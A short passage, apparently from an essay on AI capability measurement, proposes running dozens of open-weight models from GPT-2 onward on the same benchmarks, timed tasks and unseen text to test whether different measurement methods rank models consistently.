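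A small experiment could compare the methods far better than the published series can. Researchers could run a few dozen open-weight models, from GPT-2 to the present, on the same legacy benchmarks, short timed tasks and unseen text. If the methods ranked the models in the same order but with different gaps between them, the methods would differ in scale. Different rankings would mean that the methods weren't all measuring the same thing.
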